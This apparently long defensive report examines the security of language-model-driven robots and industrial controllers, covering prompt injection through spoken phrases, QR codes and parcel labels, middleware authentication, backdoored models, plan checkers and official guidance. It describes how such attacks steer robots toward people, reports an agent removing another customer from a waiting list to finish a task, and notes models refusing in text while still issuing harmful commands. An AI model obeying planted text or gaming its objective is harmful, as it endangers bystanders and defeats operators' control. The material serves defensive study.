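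The result reflects the agent's privileges more than the model's susceptibility to malicious instructions. An agent that answers questions and makes a robot walk or wave needs only a few functions and does not need to run system commands. If the agent had been able to call only "walk", "wave" and "stop", the same sentence could at worst have made the robot move or stop at the wrong moment, which might still hurt someone but would not have given a stranger control of the whole computer.

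The researchers' summary uses the word "pivot", which could mean either that the agent ran as root or that they needed another flaw to get from the agent to root. Either way, Unitree put too weak a barrier between the robot's most sensitive functions and a program that takes input from anyone within earshot.

Root access would also undermine protections such as SROS2, because an intruder who has it can normally read every key file on that computer. Limits set in software can also be bypassed. Qu and colleagues altered the control software of the G1 AIR, a consumer model, and unlocked movements that Unitree had disabled.

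Unitree can reduce this danger by removing an agent's access to system commands, which is ordinary engineering and doesn't require solving prompt injection. This would also protect the robot from mistakes the model makes when nobody is attacking it, like the one that affected Forescout's industrial controller.

In the same talk, the researchers showed a recording in which they controlled a G1 from a distance without the pairing password, through a flaw in its radio link. According to heise, Unitree replied that it can fix this flaw only in the next generation of hardware. Owners of current robots would then have to accept the flaw or keep strangers out of radio range. The team also used a flaw in the cloud service to take over G1 robots connected to the internet.

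Recorded Future describes another public demonstration with speech, at GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai. It reports that both voice commands and short-range wireless attacks hijacked robots there, and that the attacks could spread to nearby robots that were not in use.

### A robot dog that followed a QR code

The attack on the G1's agent ended in an ordinary takeover of its computer. At the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 described attacks that needed no takeover. Antipov (2026) reports in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, on the Russian site SecurityLab, that the team made a Go2 behave aggressively without breaking into its controller, stealing credentials or changing its firmware. The team used only the robot's standard camera and microphone as inputs.

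BT6 used versions 1.6 and 2.0 of Gemini Robotics-ER, a Google model that interprets scenes and plans actions for robots. The harmful requests in BT6's tests came from the robot's surroundings, whereas those in the successful 2024 RoboPAIR attack on the Go2 came from the robot's user (ASSET Center's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*).

In one test, the robot's microphone picked up phrases spoken nearby, which became part of the model's context (the text and other input it uses to choose an action). The robot could then behave more aggressively. The team compared its behaviour before, during and after the phrases. In another test, the camera captured a QR code containing an instruction to run up to a person and jump, and the robot's behaviour changed noticeably after it read the code. Bystanders might notice such an instruction on a written sign, but they cannot read a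 QR code by eye.

BT6 calls the attack "kinetic prompt injection" and divides the resulting failures into three classes.

**Unwanted movement** occurs when an outside instruction makes the robot move against its task or its safety rules. For example, a warehouse robot that should wait at a loading bay might drive forward because of a code on a parcel. The operator may still be in control and could order the robot back.

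The attacker's content in effect replaces the operator as the source of commands. A warehouse robot might abandon the dispatcher's delivery and start a job described on the parcel. Each movement could be safe and look normal on its own, so a program that checks only for dangerous movements might miss the change.

A robot can ignore, delay or reinterpret the operator's commands because of input it received earlier. In Nav2, a new goal normally replaces the current one, whatever the reason for the old goal. A language model reads the new order together with the earlier text, which may affect how it interprets the order. If the dispatcher can stop the robot only through the model, stopping it also depends on how the model interprets the command.

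This last failure is the most serious for safety because people usually correct a robot by giving it a new order. A stop button that bypasses the model would still work. It would not prevent the robot from following instructions on a parcel, but it would limit how long the robot could do so.

Antipov does not match the classes to particular tests, and the QR code clearly illustrates only one of them, unwanted movement. The article gives no trial counts or success rates. According to its headline, the robot attacked a person, but the text describes aggressive behaviour and mentions no injury. The standing instructions BT6 gave the models could also have strongly affected the results, since a robot told to help anyone nearby is more likely to obey a stranger. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that these models can take commands from their surroundings, but it gives little indication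 of how often this happens.

It is also unclear how much of the result applies to a Go2 as sold. The robot that Robey and colleagues tested in 2024 used GPT-3.5, not a Google model. An owner who connects a different model, or gives the model fewer functions, may get different results. Unitree could not fix every such combination with a firmware update, because whoever connects the model makes some of the decisions.

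### What BT6 found in the firmware

BT6 also looked for conventional flaws in the Go2. The firmware contained a skill named "attack_people" and a separate command that turns off obstacle avoidance. The skill's name does not show what it does. The command matters regardless, because obstacle avoidance cannot protect people from a misled model if the model can turn it off.

According to Antipov, the team found weaknesses in wireless updates and in access to location data, along with several flaws that could let an attacker run code over the local network, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. These are separate from the problem of a model following instructions in a QR code, and fixing either would not fix the other.

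The team also reported ways around earlier fixes and a way to affect the storage the robot uses for a factory reset. Owners may therefore be unable to rely on a reset to remove an intrusion.

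## What changes when a language model gives the commands

None of the four systems checks whether a command is what the operator wanted. This mattered less when a program turned each of the operator's button presses into one fixed command. A language model writes its commands after reading the operator's request along with labels, documents and sensor descriptions, some of which come from strangers.

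### What each system checks

The table assumes that the owner has set up SROS2, MAVLink signing and OPC UA properly.

| Check | ROS 2 by default | SROS2 | Signed MAVLink | OPC UA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sent the command? | No | Yes, by enclave | Only that the sender has the shared key | Yes, both the program and the user |
| Did anyone alter it? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it fresh? | No | Partly | Yes, but less reliably after a restart | Yes |
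| May this sender give this command? | No | By topic or action, not by value | No | By role and catalogue entry |
| Does it match the operator's wish? | No | No | No | No |

Fazzari's design for SROS2 does not list replay protection as a separate feature. Nodes agree on new secrets when they connect, so messages recorded before the last restart should fail if replayed. Within a session, replay protection depends on how the robot's DDS product numbers messages. MAVLink's timestamps are less reliable after a restart because, as PX4 warns, the saved time can be outdated.

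OPC UA has the most complete checks. The OPC Foundation's security model requires sequence numbers and timestamps on messages between a client and a server, which must close their channel if a number is missing. The client and server can therefore detect both blocked and repeated messages.

OPC UA also has a publish-and-subscribe mode, in which a group of programs shares one key. The OPC Foundation gives the example of a controller that publishes to three operator screens. An attacker who takes over one screen can publish false messages that the other two cannot distinguish from the controller's. In this mode, OPC UA's check on the sender is about as weak as MAVLink's.

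The standard requires the "None" setting to be off by default, but the surveys of internet-facing devices found that many OPC UA servers fall short of what the table describes.

Every entry in the last row is "No" because the operator's request may exist only in a chat window or the dispatcher's head, where the robot cannot compare it with the command.

### One command from three sources

Suppose a dispatcher wants a robot to take parts to zone A, but the robot receives a command to go to zone B. Zone B is an empty storage area, so the only harm is a late delivery. The command could come from a visitor's laptop, a model misled by a label, or a model that made a mistake.

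With ROS 2's default settings, the robot accepts the visitor's command. The other three systems reject it because the visitor's laptop has no SROS2 credentials, no MAVLink key, and no certificate that the OPC UA controller trusts. If the visitor instead changes the dispatcher's command on its way to the robot, the check for alteration blocks it. The check for freshness should block a replay of yesterday's command to go to zone B.

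In the next case, a box has a label with an instruction to go to zone B, and the model follows it. The connector sends the command with its own valid credentials. Nobody has altered or replayed the message, so the checks on sender, alteration and freshness all pass.

Only the permission check could stop this command, and only if the connector is never allowed to send the robot to zone B. SROS2 cannot allow one zone and forbid the other, because both use the same navigation action. An OPC UA controller could, if it offered a separate method for each zone and the connector's role allowed only one of them. But the controller would then also refuse on days when the dispatcher wants the robot in zone B, because the permission depends on the connector's role and not on that day's deliveries.

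Permissions still limit the damage a misled model can do. David C advises developers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the functions the model can call. A label that misleads the model can cause a late delivery if the connector can only choose between storage zones, but it could lead to an injury if the connector can also turn off obstacle avoidance.

In one example from the OPC Foundation's list of threats, an attacker does harm with a valid command by replaying a recorded message to open a valve at the wrong time. The controller can recognise that message as old. A misled language model writes a new message each time, with a current timestamp and the next sequence number, so checking the message's age would not reveal the problem.

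In the last case, there is no label and no attacker. The dispatcher types "take these to zone A, not zone B as usual", and the model wrongly chooses zone B. The connector sends the same command as before and every check gives the same result, so the middleware cannot tell whether the model was deceived or made a mistake.

A model can also interpret a request correctly but fulfil it in a way nobody wanted. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, issued a warning after such an incident. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* reports that an AI agent removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's task. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not reverse it. The agency calls this "specification gaming", which means achieving the stated objective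 through a shortcut that conflicts with the user's intention.

If a dispatcher asks a language model to make room in zone A of a warehouse, the model might send away another team's robot. A check that compares the command with the dispatcher's words might not catch this, because operators want many things they don't think to say, and this dispatcher never mentioned the other team.

### Six crossings between trusted and untrusted parts

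The threat model that Nagaraja and colleagues published in April 2026 has two trust boundaries, one around the server and one around the robot. Data crosses these boundaries at six points. The researchers checked each point for six kinds of threat: false identity, tampering, deniable actions, leaked information, blocked service and unauthorised privileges.

The first two columns of the table describe the crossings. The last applies the researchers' findings to the question of what authentication would miss.

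| Crossing | What passes through it | What a check on the sender would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and server | Tasks, status reports | A harmful request from an operator who has logged in |
| Server and cloud model | Prompts, plans | An unsafe plan from the genuine model |
| External camera and server | Video | Misleading text in front of a genuine camera |
| Outside services and the planning system | Maps, weather, reference text | False content from a service the system normally uses |
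| Server and robot | Commands, status, sensor data | An unsafe command from the genuine server |
| Robot and surroundings | Movement, sensor readings | False signs and objects, which have no sender to check |

The protections in ROS 2, MAVLink and OPC UA mainly apply to the link between the server and the robot. They can do little about an operator's wording or a sign on a wall. Even on that link, an outsider can try to alter a command, someone can disturb the sensor data the robot sends back, and text picked up by the robot's camera can travel to the model. Encryption helps against the outsider but does not stop misleading text from reaching the model.

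Because the researchers treat the model as an "untrusted advisor", the designer must not rely on its plans, even if nobody has attacked the model. The robot still needs those plans to do its job, so something other than the model has to check them.

The server should make that check before it sends the command. In the design that Nagaraja and colleagues analysed, the server turns the model's advice into commands and sends them with its own authority. To the robot, each command looks like any other from a trusted server. The researchers found that the design relies entirely on the model's safety training to reject a bad plan, although hostile instructions are meant to overcome that training.

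The owner also cannot see some inputs. A cloud model may consult an outside service directly while it prepares a plan. That service could return a false statement about the site's safety rules, and the owner's server would receive only the finished plan, with no record that the model consulted anything. A sentence planted by an attacker can also remain in the server's memory of a job and influence later plans after its source is gone.

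The analysis covers one robot and a design on paper. It leaves out tampering with the model's training and attackers who start with privileged access. This design has no check on plans, but other systems have at least part of one, such as the fence in DroneServer. Running the model on the robot would remove the network link to the cloud, but the model would still read the same signs and labels.

### Finding the cause afterwards

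When a robot arrives in the wrong zone, the owner needs to know why, because the remedies differ. If a stranger had a key, the owner must replace the key. If a label misled the model, the owner must find the label and learn which other robots have read it. If the model made a mistake on its own, neither step helps, and the owner may have to change the model, its instructions or its functions.

OPC UA comes closest to providing the necessary record. A client that supports auditing gives each log entry a number and sends that number with the request, and the server stores it in its own log. An investigator can therefore trace a new speed limit from the controller, through any servers in between, to the program that requested it.

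If a model chose the speed limit, the audit trail ends at the connector. The OPC Foundation considers a whole system to lack auditing if one server in the chain cannot write log entries. By the same reasoning, a connector that does not record what the model read leaves a gap in the audit trail for every command it sends.

Signatures do not reliably show who decided to issue a command, because a signature identifies only the holder of a key. When an engineer signs with a smart card, the key holder is usually also the person who made the decision, but when a connector signs, the signature identifies only the program that transmitted the command. The OPC Foundation warns that once someone uses stolen credentials, everything they do may "appear legitimate". Everything a misled model does may also appear legitimate, but the owner has no stolen password to cancel.

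The other systems record less. SROS2 has no log of its own, and MAVLink advises developers to remove signatures from log files.

Nagaraja and colleagues found this problem at all six crossings. Their design has no tamper-evident logs (records that reveal later changes) of its prompts, plans, sensor data or commands. The cloud provider provides no cryptographic proof of its model's output, and the external camera does not sign or timestamp its pictures. After an accident, investigators would be unable to tell whether the cause was the operator's instruction, the model's plan, a sensor reading or interference on the network.

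Six agencies from five countries jointly issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which lists accountability as a separate class of risk. CISA (2026), one of the six, refers to "accountability gaps" in its announcement.

David C suggests that developers may need to log the model's full input and output, along with its function calls. In the design by Nagaraja and colleagues, the prompt builder would be the best place to record the input, because the operator's request, the camera descriptions and the stored text are still separate when they reach it. The log would contain business data and perhaps descriptions of staff, so the owner would have to restrict who can read it as well as who can change it.

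Even a complete log can show only that the model read the label, not that the label caused the choice. To test for that, investigators could run the same prompt many times with and without the label. If the model chose zone B in 90 of 100 runs with the label and 2 of 100 without it, the label would be the likely cause. Counts of 6 and 4 would be too close to show whether the label had any effect.

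Rerunning the model once is not a sufficient test because developers usually build some randomness into a model's answers, as CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* explains. The test also needs the same version of the model, which a cloud provider may have replaced by then. The guidance adds that a reliable audit trail of an AI system's decisions may be hard to produce even where regulations require one.

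### The case for fixing the middleware first

A robot with ROS 2's default settings accepts speed commands from any program on its network. An attacker who can reach that network can send commands directly, and so has no reason to try to trick the model with a deceptive label. Dorzhiev concedes that this applies to the false sensor readings in RIPA. Direct commands also work regardless of which model the robot uses, unlike the injected texts.

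The scale of the middleware problem is also better documented. Internet surveys have counted exposed ROS, DDS and OPC UA systems, but the experiments with language models show only what can happen, not how many machines are at risk. Nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection completely, although engineers do know how to authenticate a command. An owner with a limited budget could therefore reasonably spend all of it on securing the middleware.

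This is a good argument for securing the middleware first. If any laptop can drive a robot, that is a more urgent problem for its owner than hidden text in delivery notes. Unprotected middleware is probably the larger problem among machines in use today.

But fixing it does not stop attackers from misleading the model through text it reads. Someone who writes a misleading label needs no key or network connection, and may never enter the building. A closed network does not help either if staff bring in documents that the model reads, as in the factory pump test.

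The two kinds of attack also leave different evidence. A monitoring program can look for speed commands from an unfamiliar publisher, but a misled model's commands come from the usual publisher and leave what Dorzhiev calls "internally consistent logs".

The two weaknesses can also make each other worse. On an unprotected network, a misled model may be able to use every topic its connector can reach, whereas SROS2 can limit it to navigation goals. Securing the middleware therefore reduces the harm a misled model can do, but does not prevent anyone from misleading it.

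### Human operators make mistakes too

Dispatchers sometimes press the wrong button, and criminals deceive employees with false emails and phone calls. If a caller posing as the manager persuades the dispatcher to send the robot to zone B, the middleware will accept that command too, because it has never checked whether an operator was mistaken or deceived.

Factories already build machines that tolerate bad commands. Speed limits, physical barriers and stop buttons work whether a person or a model gives the commands. A model doesn't get tired at the end of a shift, and the models that Hofmann and colleagues tested carried out most commands correctly. If an owner accepts human operators despite their errors, it seems inconsistent to reject a model merely because it can also be wrong.

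The objection is right that perfection is the wrong standard, and the experiments do not show that models make more mistakes than people. RIPA's success rates, for example, have no human baseline. To settle the question, researchers would have to give people and models the same job with the same misleading labels. However, replacing a person with a model changes more than the number of errors.

A human operator usually sees what one command does before giving the next, but a model may send several at once, as some did in the drone trials. A supervisor then has less time to notice a mistake, and the later commands may already have been sent.

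Deceiving a human dispatcher usually affects the robots on one shift, and another dispatcher may see through the trick and warn colleagues. A company may use the same language model for its whole fleet, however, so a label that misleads one robot will probably mislead others. Using one model also lets the company correct every robot at once, but somebody has to discover the problem first.

A language model may receive text from a box label, hidden text and the contents of a QR code in the same prompt as the operator's request. A human dispatcher knows that a label on a box is not an order from the manager, and people cannot read hidden text or QR codes by eye. Some tricks therefore work on models that would not work on a person, although the reverse is probably also true.

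**Accountability.** An investigator can ask a human dispatcher what happened. The dispatcher may forget or lie, but can also name the caller, and the employer can train or discipline the dispatcher. A model can also generate an explanation, but that text may not describe what led to the command. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate warn that errors are harder to diagnose and correct because a model's decisions are difficult to understand. The people who chose, connected and supervised the model then have less evidence for dividing responsibility among themselves.

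A model also rarely replaces the person completely, and the dispatcher often stays on as a supervisor. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate warn that people who rely heavily on AI can lose the skills to run equipment without it and may miss safety information that the AI missed. False alarms can distract them and lead to further mistakes. A fair comparison is therefore between an operator who gives the commands and a model whose supervisor may have stopped paying close attention.

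The two agencies and their partners conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control, mainly because models are unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. That advice would apply even if nobody attacked the model. The agencies and partners describe language models as typically found in a company's business systems, often working on data exported from the plant. A connector that lets a model change a controller's settings puts the model much closer to the machinery.

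This advice concerns safety decisions, such as whether a person is clear of a machine. It does not rule out other uses of a model, like choosing between two empty storage zones. But an ordinary command can become a safety decision when someone walks into the aisle.

### Harmful orders that a model might refuse

A language model may refuse a harmful command that an ordinary interface would pass on, such as an angry employee's order for a robot to block an emergency exit. Most of the direct harmful requests in the study by Robey and colleagues failed, whereas an interface that carried out any valid command would not have rejected them.

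This protection would be useful where the middleware has none. An employee with a valid login, or an outsider with a stolen password, passes every identity and permission check. The model may be the only part of the system that takes a command's purpose into account. It can also respond to an unclear order with a question, as GPT-5 mini did once in the factory test.

But in the same study, requests that described only the movements and not their harmful purpose nearly always succeeded. The employee at the emergency exit would only have to give the location and leave out the reason. Newer models may be harder to mislead this way, particularly if they have information about what is at that location.

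In their survey, Huang and colleagues describe research on "safety misalignment", a failure in which a model declines a request in its reply but still produces the harmful commands. An operator who reads only the reply would think that the protection had worked, so tests of a robot's refusals have to examine the commands that reach the machine. They also note that rewording an instruction disrupts robots more than it disrupts the same kind of model in ordinary text tasks, so a model that behaves well in a chat program may not do so in a robot.

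Refusing an order can also be the wrong choice. A model might decline to move a robot away from a fire because the order mentions danger. A trained operator can predict what a button on an ordinary interface will do, but it is harder to predict whether a model will refuse an order.

The benefit of a model refusing harmful orders also has to outweigh the harmful commands that the model introduces. A model that can command the robot may refuse an angry employee's order but later follow an instruction that a stranger wrote on a label. Which happens more often depends on who works at the site and what the model reads there. The owner can separate the two effects, because a model can object to someone else's command without being able to command the robot itself.

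## Safeguards between the model and the machine

A language model's command passes through several programs and devices before anything moves, and an owner can put a safeguard at each stage. The safeguards nearest the motor are the simplest and the hardest to deceive because they do not use information about the command's purpose. Without that information, however, they cannot distinguish a delivery to the right zone from one to the wrong zone. Safeguards nearer the model can, but they are slower and sometimes make mistakes.

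### Emergency stops

A hardwired emergency stop uses its own circuit to brake the motors or cut their power. Its signal does not pass through the middleware or the model, so hidden text in a prompt cannot override it.

An emergency stop button works only if someone presses it, and CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators become aware of it. Stopping can also be dangerous. A drone will fall if its motors stop, and a plant may need a cooling pump to keep running, so designers have to choose a safe state for each machine in advance.

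A stop also interrupts the work. The two agencies advise owners to have a way to return to ordinary automation or manual control, but manual control may not last long. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours, according to an industry coalition's report described in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). A plant that loses only its language model may be better off if its ordinary automation still works.

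The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants AI agents to have an emergency shutdown safeguard, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. But if the model has already sent a navigation goal, the navigation software Nav2 can keep driving the robot towards it after the model is off. To stop the machine, the safeguard also has to cancel the model's unfinished commands.

### A speed limit the model cannot raise

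In the earlier example of the transport cart, the connector's account could raise the speed limit from 1 to 2 metres a second.

Suppose the owner moves the limit to a separate safety controller, which only a technician standing at the cart can change. Every speed request passes through this controller on its way to the motor, and the controller applies one rule:

permitted speed = the smaller of the requested speed and 1 metre a second

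The cart's speed is limited to 1 metre a second. If the model requests 2 metres a second, the cart moves at 1, but requests for lower speeds, such as 0.5, are carried out unchanged. The limit applies whether a request results from manipulated input to the model, a model error or an intruder on the network.

The value of 1 comes from the distance the cart needs to stop. Suppose its safety scanner triggers the brakes when something is within 1 metre, the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, and the cart then slows by 1 metre a second every second:

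stopping distance = speed × response time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

At 1 metre a second, the cart needs 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 metres to stop, so it stops 20 centimetres short of a person standing in the aisle. At 2 metres a second, it needs 0.6 + 2 = 2.6 metres and would hit the person at about 1.8 metres a second. A real installation needs a larger margin, because people walk towards carts and heavy loads take longer to stop.

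The limit must be somewhere the model cannot change it. If it is a setting on a ROS node, a connector that can change such settings may be able to raise it. The limit must also be the last step before the motor, because a program that sends commands directly to the wheels would bypass a limit applied earlier.

With the speed limit, a 60-metre trip takes a minute instead of half a minute, even when the aisle is empty. The limit also doesn't stop a cart from going to the wrong zone at a safe speed or parking in front of an emergency exit.

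### Geofences and failsafes

The autopilot compares the drone's position with the geofence and, if the drone crosses it, takes the action the owner has chosen, such as landing or returning home. DroneServer's fence is in the connector, so it checks only commands sent through it. A fence in the autopilot also applies to commands from the pilot, another onboard computer or an intruder.

The autopilot's geofence relies on the drone's estimated position, which a false satellite signal can shift. It also permits any action inside the boundary, including landing on a person. A model with the shared MAVLink key may also be able to move the geofence unless the connector or another program blocks such changes.

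A fence also reduces the area where a drone can fly, because it must leave room for the drone to stop. A drone flying at 10 metres per second that decelerates at 2.5 metres per second squared needs 20 metres to stop. On a site 100 metres square, a fence set 20 metres inside each edge leaves an area 60 metres square, or 36% of the site. Flying more slowly would allow a narrower margin.

Failsafes respond to problems such as a low battery or a lost connection. They protect a drone when the model or its connector stops working, but a misled model may keep sending correctly formed commands on time, so the failsafe detects no lost connection.

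### Credentials for the model alone

The next safeguard limits which commands the model may send. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise developers to give each AI agent its own cryptographic keys and the fewest permissions its task requires. They also recommend keeping a register of approved agents and refusing access to any key that is not on it. With these measures, the owner can revoke the model's access after an incident without locking out the operators.

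Separate keys do not settle whose permissions should apply when a model acts for an engineer. If the connector uses only its own account, it may do things the engineer is not allowed to do. If it uses the engineer's account, an attacker who plants an instruction in text the model reads can use all the engineer's permissions. A safer rule is to allow a command only if both the connector and the engineer have permission for it. OPC UA suits this rule because it already identifies the program and the user separately.

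For high-impact actions, the agencies recommend giving an agent credentials only when it needs them. For example, a supervisor might give the connector the maintenance role for ten minutes. An instruction hidden in a manual could still succeed during those ten minutes, but would fail if the model read it later. The agencies also want the system to check permission for each request, because a decision made at startup may be out of date.

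This takes administrative work, and it cannot replace the other safeguards, since permissions like those in SROS2 cannot allow zone A while forbidding zone B. But it moves away from the old assumption that everything inside the network is trustworthy. In April 2026, CISA (2026) and other US government bodies published a guide to applying "zero trust" in industrial control. Under this approach, a program must prove its identity and its right to act even if it is already on the plant's network.

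### Asking a person first

The NCSC distinguishes three levels of human involvement, according to digit.fyi. A human "in the loop" approves each action before it happens. A human "on the loop" watches and can intervene. When humans are "out of the loop", nobody reviews the actions. For riskier uses, it recommends combining human oversight with technical controls, and naming the people responsible for what the agent does.

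A dispatcher who asked for zone A can reject a command to go to zone B, even if the command is within the speed limit. This works only if the confirmation screen shows the actual command. Ordinary software should generate the confirmation message from the command, because a model can write "zone A" in its summary and "zone B" in its function call.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Some drone connectors fall short of this because they rely on the model to ask for approval. The agencies suggest ranking actions by their possible impact, their likelihood and whether they are reversible.

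A dispatcher who had to approve every robot movement, at 300 a shift and five seconds each, would spend 25 minutes a shift on approvals. If one movement in 1,000 is wrong, the dispatcher would see a bad one about every three shifts, after hundreds of good ones. Many people would have stopped reading the requests by then, like the engineer in the factory pump test who clicked "always accept".

Sending the dispatcher fewer requests would help. If the system sends them only for a changed speed limit or a trip outside the usual zones, the dispatcher may see five a shift and have time to think about each. The other 295 movements would then need a different safeguard.

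### A second model that checks the first

A plan checker can examine every command a model issues, whereas RIPA's filter inspects the text going into the model. This makes the checker useful against models with planted behaviour, which input filters may miss. Someone has tampered with the training of such a model so that it works normally until a particular cue makes it choose a different action.

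Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Action*, tested a checker against this danger at Purdue University. Four tampered models with 7 to 9 billion parameters controlled a robot in a simple simulator and a small robot car, both through ROS 2. A separate language model, Llama 3 8B, compared the operator's request with the proposed command. If they did not match, the system blocked the command and displayed a warning.

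| | Without the checker | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 83% | About 20% |
| Normal commands carried out correctly | Over 93% | About the same |
| Time from request to movement | Under 1 second | 8–9 seconds |

The times exclude one of the four models, whose speed varied too much after the tampering.

The checker prevented about three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and it hardly interfered with normal work. But one attack in five still succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, an attacker who tried five times would have about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of succeeding at least once. The blocked attempts would produce warnings, though, so an attentive operator might intervene first.

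A cart travelling at 1 metre a second covers 8 or 9 metres while this checker is working, so it cannot wait for approval before it brakes. The same delay would hardly matter before a ten-minute delivery. It therefore makes sense to use the checker on navigation goals before the robot acts on them, and to leave braking to faster equipment. Better hardware or a faster model would probably shorten the delay.

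The checker should also help against prompt injection, although Xie and Wei-Kocsis did not test this. It reads only the operator's request and the command, so text on a parcel never reaches it directly. If the dispatcher asks for zone A and a label causes the main model to choose zone B, the checker can still detect the mismatch. But if the dispatcher asks the robot to take a parcel "where the label says", the checker can't verify the command without the label, and giving it the label would expose it to the same text that misled the main model.

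The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because the robot had a few simple movements and a successful attack made it do something other than what the operator had just requested. With so few commands, ordinary software could do much of the checking in a fraction of a second. A language model is more useful for checking long plans, where the harm may come from several steps together.

### Harmful steps in household plans

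*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), a Binghamton University project, used language models to judge whether longer robot plans were safe. The team started with 750 harmless household plans from a simulator and inserted harmful steps to imitate the output of a planner under attack, rather than testing models with planted behaviour. The results therefore measure how well the judges recognised bad plans, not how far they reduced an attack's success rate.

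The researchers wrote 91 examples of harmful behaviour, including fire risks, property damage and the loss of important items. The harmful steps were next to each other in the easy cases and separated by at least five harmless steps in the hard ones. In a demonstration, a real robot arm threw away a medicine container. A judge had to follow several steps to realise that the medicine would go into the bin with the box that held it.

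In the simplest method, the judge read the whole plan and a description of the home once:

| Judge | Harmful plans it caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 mini | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.0% | 90.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.5% | 96.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.7% | 92.4% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 53.2% | 91.4% |
| Phi-4 | 50.7% | 90.3% |

As judges, Phi-4 missed almost half the harmful plans, while Grok-3 mini missed fewer than one in twenty. Altaweel and colleagues suggest that the better judges may have had more safety training or more practice in step-by-step reasoning, but they could not verify how the companies trained the models. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

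PROTEA's full method removes irrelevant objects from the description and then checks the plan one step at a time. After each safe step, a second call to a model works out how the home has changed. This helped the three weakest judges find more harmful plans, including the hard ones.

Showing the judges one step at a time made the three strongest ones worse. They caught about as many harmful plans as before, but the share of their alarms that were correct fell from 90% to 81% for GPT-4o mini, from 96% to 75% for gpt-oss-120b and from 93% to 69% for Grok-3 mini. They flagged ordinary actions, such as walking towards a bin, and treated wasteful actions, such as throwing away clean towels, as harmful.

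The researchers did not report the added delay, but a safe 20-step plan needs 40 model calls under the full method, compared with one under the simplest. An owner with a strong judge would pay for many more calls and get more false alarms.

A larger share of alarms would probably be false in a warehouse, where harmful plans are much rarer than in the test. Suppose a judge catches 95% of harmful plans and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. If 10 plans in 10,000 are harmful, it catches 9 or 10 of them but also flags about 200 safe ones. Around 95% of its alarms are false, and the people reviewing them may start approving plans by habit.

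The checkers in the two studies also test for different things, so guarding against both harmful and mistaken commands requires both checks. PROTEA's judge assesses whether a plan is harmful, so it would probably approve a mistaken trip to an empty storage zone. The ROS 2 checker assesses whether a command matches the request, so it could catch that mistake, but its test gives no grounds for blocking an employee's order to obstruct an emergency exit.

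### Logs that reveal tampering

A log can help the owner find out which safeguard failed, although it cannot stop a command. In a signed log, a program attaches a cryptographic code to each entry. If each entry also includes a short fingerprint of the one before it, changing or removing an entry in the middle causes a mismatch with the fingerprint in the next entry. Someone could still cut off the end of the log without causing a mismatch, so the owner needs to keep a copy on another computer.

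The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete them. A separate program has to record the agent's actions, because a misled agent with write access could delete or rewrite the evidence. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate also recommend that the log identify the AI separately from ordinary users and machines. An investigator could then tell whether the model or an engineer changed a speed limit.

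The signature proves only that nobody altered an entry after the program signed it. If a hijacked sensor reports an obstacle that does not exist, the log will contain the false reading with a valid signature.

Text logs take little storage. DroneServer's list of function descriptions is about 90 kilobytes. A robot that logged a prompt of that size every minute would produce about 130 megabytes a day, and much less if the program saved the repeated descriptions only once. Camera images need far more space, and investigators need time to find the relevant entry among thousands of similar ones.

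### The official guidance

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, published the most directly relevant advice, a set of principles for AI in industrial control. They advise owners to understand AI's risks, consider whether they need it, set up clear responsibilities and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

The advice quoted earlier against letting language models make safety decisions concerns physical safety, such as protecting people from moving machinery, not computer security. The wording, "almost certainly should not", is strong, but it is not a legal ban because the document is voluntary.

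It also does not forbid a model from controlling equipment, but in a separate recommendation the agencies advise owners to "limit active control" by AI without a human in the loop. They suggest sending data out of the plant's network to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent access to the network. They also want owners to set thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control, and to test an AI system on separate equipment before connecting it to production.

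A connector that lets a model write to a live controller gives the model the kind of inbound access this arrangement avoids. An owner who follows the advice would need a good reason to use one, and would need to put a person or an enforced limit between the model and any dangerous action.

The nearest successor to the December principles is the May 2026 guidance on AI agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. It covers office computing and refers owners of industrial equipment back to those principles. It is stricter in one respect, because the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest giving agents little autonomy at first and increasing it gradually, with a way to reduce it after failures.

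*NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the NCSC called for oversight, tight access controls and sandboxing for agents. Sandboxing means running a program in an isolated environment that limits what it can affect. According to digit.fyi, the NCSC also warned developers not to rely on prompting alone. A prompt telling the model never to exceed 1 metre a second is therefore no substitute for the safety controller on the cart. CIR Magazine describes the advice as interim, pending formal guidance.

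### Advice only, or control within limits

One way to apply this guidance is to limit the model to reading data and making suggestions, while a person enters any command through the ordinary controls. The connector then needs only read access, and the owner can confirm that it has nothing more by checking one account's permissions, without predicting what the model will do.

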